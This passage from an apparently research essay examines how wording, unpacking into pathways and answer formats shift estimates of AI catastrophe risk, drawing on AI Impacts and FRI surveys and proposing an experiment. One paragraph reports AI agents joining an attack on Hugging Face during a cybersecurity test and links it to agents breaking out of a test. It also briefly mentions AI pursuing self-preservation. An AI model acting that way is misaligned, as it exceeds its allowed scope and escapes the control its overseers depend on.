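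If the wording did bring a neglected pathway to mind, the result is mixed evidence for displacement. It suggests that researchers give loss of control a lot of weight, so their risk estimates could fall a lot if they stopped thinking about it. But it also suggests that the general question does not bring loss of control fully to mind for everyone, which would leave less for other pathways to displace.

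#### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis included 1,580 researchers. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, and the median had risen from 5% to 10%. Researchers still disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%.

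The mean for all three versions was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers. If about half of these people answered the general version, as in 2023, the other two versions together averaged about 18%. The mean for the loss-of-control version could be above that only if the mean for the next-100-years version was below it. That would repeat the earlier pattern, but the combined figure is equally compatible with no difference between them.

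#### Dividing 100% among several outcomes

Another comparison in the 2023 survey is closer to support theory's original predictions. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, below the means of 14% to 19% for the three extinction questions.

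The format that asks about "extremely bad" outcomes also names good and neutral ones, which the extinction questions leave implicit. Support theory predicts that unpacking the alternative in this way will lower the judged probability of the bad outcome. Otherwise, one would expect "extremely bad" to receive a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment, because it covers more than those two outcomes and respondents could assume that very capable machines would arrive.

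The example in brackets may also have lowered the answers. Some respondents might have judged the whole category by extinction, which is among the least likely outcomes in it. The two formats differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as for two of the three extinction questions.

#### Thinking about particular occupations

Comparing forecast dates seems to show that people assign much lower probabilities after thinking about components. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The second group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

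The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Portfolio reports dates of 2042 and 2098 in the later survey, a gap of 56 years. A later date means a lower probability of full automation by any given year, and Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may have contributed to the later dates for occupations.

However, listing occupations differs from listing pathways because full automation requires machines to master every occupation, while a catastrophe can happen through just one pathway. A single difficult occupation can therefore reasonably delay the date of full automation. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the question about tasks came with an assumption about uninterrupted scientific progress.

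### Answer formats and very small numbers

The largest effect of wording on judgments of AI risk appeared in 2023 work by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. A full six orders is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

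The people who gave the much lower estimates had first seen examples of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". This was not unpacking, because the examples were not ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But it suggests that a message meant to measure the effect of AI pathways alone should not place tiny probabilities beside them.

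AI Impacts doubts that this result undermines its surveys. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to give a whole number, would presumably answer 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI also give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who have thought less. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the FRI effect. These replies make it less likely that experts share the graduates' extreme sensitivity, but they don't show which format gives more accurate answers.

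FRI's panel of AI experts illustrates a different problem of format. FRI asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each detailed scenario of AI progress as the closest match to reality. Experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which is not the same as giving it a 23% probability. FRI corrected its description of the answers after a reader's criticism, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records.

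This format has an advantage for testing concrete scenarios. The closest match need not be correct in every detail, so added detail counts against a scenario much less than it should in a literal forecast. But the answer also depends on the other scenarios in the set, so the format cannot replace a direct comparison between a packed and an unpacked description.

### Experiments with messages about AI risk

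AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it, and 12 did not change it.

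In the main poll of 500 people, which included no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The contrast with the first poll fits support theory, since a counterargument adds support to the alternative. However, this contrast does not show that the arguments themselves can backfire, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to the polls.

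The ranking of the arguments is more relevant to typicality. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates most, followed by those about dangerous new agents. One of the successful arguments, from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. One would expect this pattern if believable but neglected pathways raise the estimates.

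This evidence is weak, though. About 45 of the 500 participants saw each of the eleven arguments. One argument was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones. AI Impacts also describes the project as a casual poll without careful error checking.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the average participant had started at 24%. A commenter suggested that the 5% figure had lowered people's estimates. The answer buttons may have had a similar effect, since people gave lower first estimates when the options included "less than 1%" and "1–5%".

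Other studies mostly tested whether people become more worried after receiving arguments or new information. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. In an undated pilot by Wilson, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned after a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Neither study tested unpacking, because both gave people new arguments rather than just a longer description of the same event.

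A list of pathways could also raise specialists' estimates of the risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The other 79% might have overlooked a pathway based on this idea.

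*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a survey experiment that includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers compare people's views before and after reading to check whether a single session can change them at all. They mainly study language that describes AI as if it were human, and the packets do not vary the pathways while keeping the event the same.

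No published study seems to have varied how typical the listed AI pathways are, or tested whether language models give different probabilities for packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event.

### An experiment on typical and atypical pathways

A direct test needs a clearly defined outcome. "Disempowerment" is a poor choice because people may disagree about what counts. An AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population would work better, and FRI has already asked about this outcome, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. The question should also state the alternative, "as opposed to no such catastrophe", and give a date, such as 2100.

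Before the main experiment, a separate sample from the same population would rate perhaps 40 pathways on how good an example of an AI catastrophe each one is, how likely it is, and how similar it is to the others. Another group would read only the packed description and write down what came to mind, to show which pathways people tend to overlook. The study of 16 public concerns by Travis M. in *Study Report* could supply some of the items.

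Existing surveys cannot replace these ratings. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. But a person may worry about false information because it seems likely, even if it is a poor example of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. Researchers also disagree with one another. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

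The ratings would also have to be recent. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The L.A. Times connects the attack with long-standing fears about losing control of AI. A pathway that begins with agents breaking out of a test may have seemed like science fiction in 2024. It may now be one of the first people think of, though nobody seems to have measured the change.

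The main experiment would randomly assign people to a packed description, a list of typical pathways or a list of atypical ones. The two lists should be equally long, readable and varied, and should end with the same catch-all. If the atypical pathways were also the least likely, either property could explain a drop in the estimated risk, so a fourth group should see atypical pathways that people rate as fairly likely once they think of them.

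| Description | Support theory predicts | The narrow interpretation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pathways listed | Same as packed, or higher | Same as packed |
| Atypical, unlikely pathways listed | Same as packed, or higher | Lower than packed |
| Atypical, fairly likely pathways listed | Same as packed, or higher | Higher than packed |

The experiment should use several lists of each kind, because the 2001 study used seven items, which left it unclear how far its result extends. Each pathway should also name the main cause of the deaths, so that the pathways are mutually exclusive. Otherwise, a "virus" and "loss of control" would describe the same catastrophe in two ways.

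Participants should type a percentage, with decimals if they wish, because answer buttons and examples of tiny risks can influence their estimates. The researchers would then ask them whether a catastrophe by an unlisted route would count. Participants who say no have misread the description, and the researchers could check whether the effect remains when they are excluded.

An experiment would need large groups because estimates of the risk vary widely. Answers to the general question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 920 for a 3-point difference. Estimates from the public may vary even more.

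Averages alone would still miss a case like Leo and Maya's, where a list moves different readers in opposite directions. To detect this, researchers could ask participants a few weeks before the main judgment what an AI catastrophe brings to mind and how likely they find various pathways. Asking immediately before the judgment would unpack the event for everyone, including the packed group.
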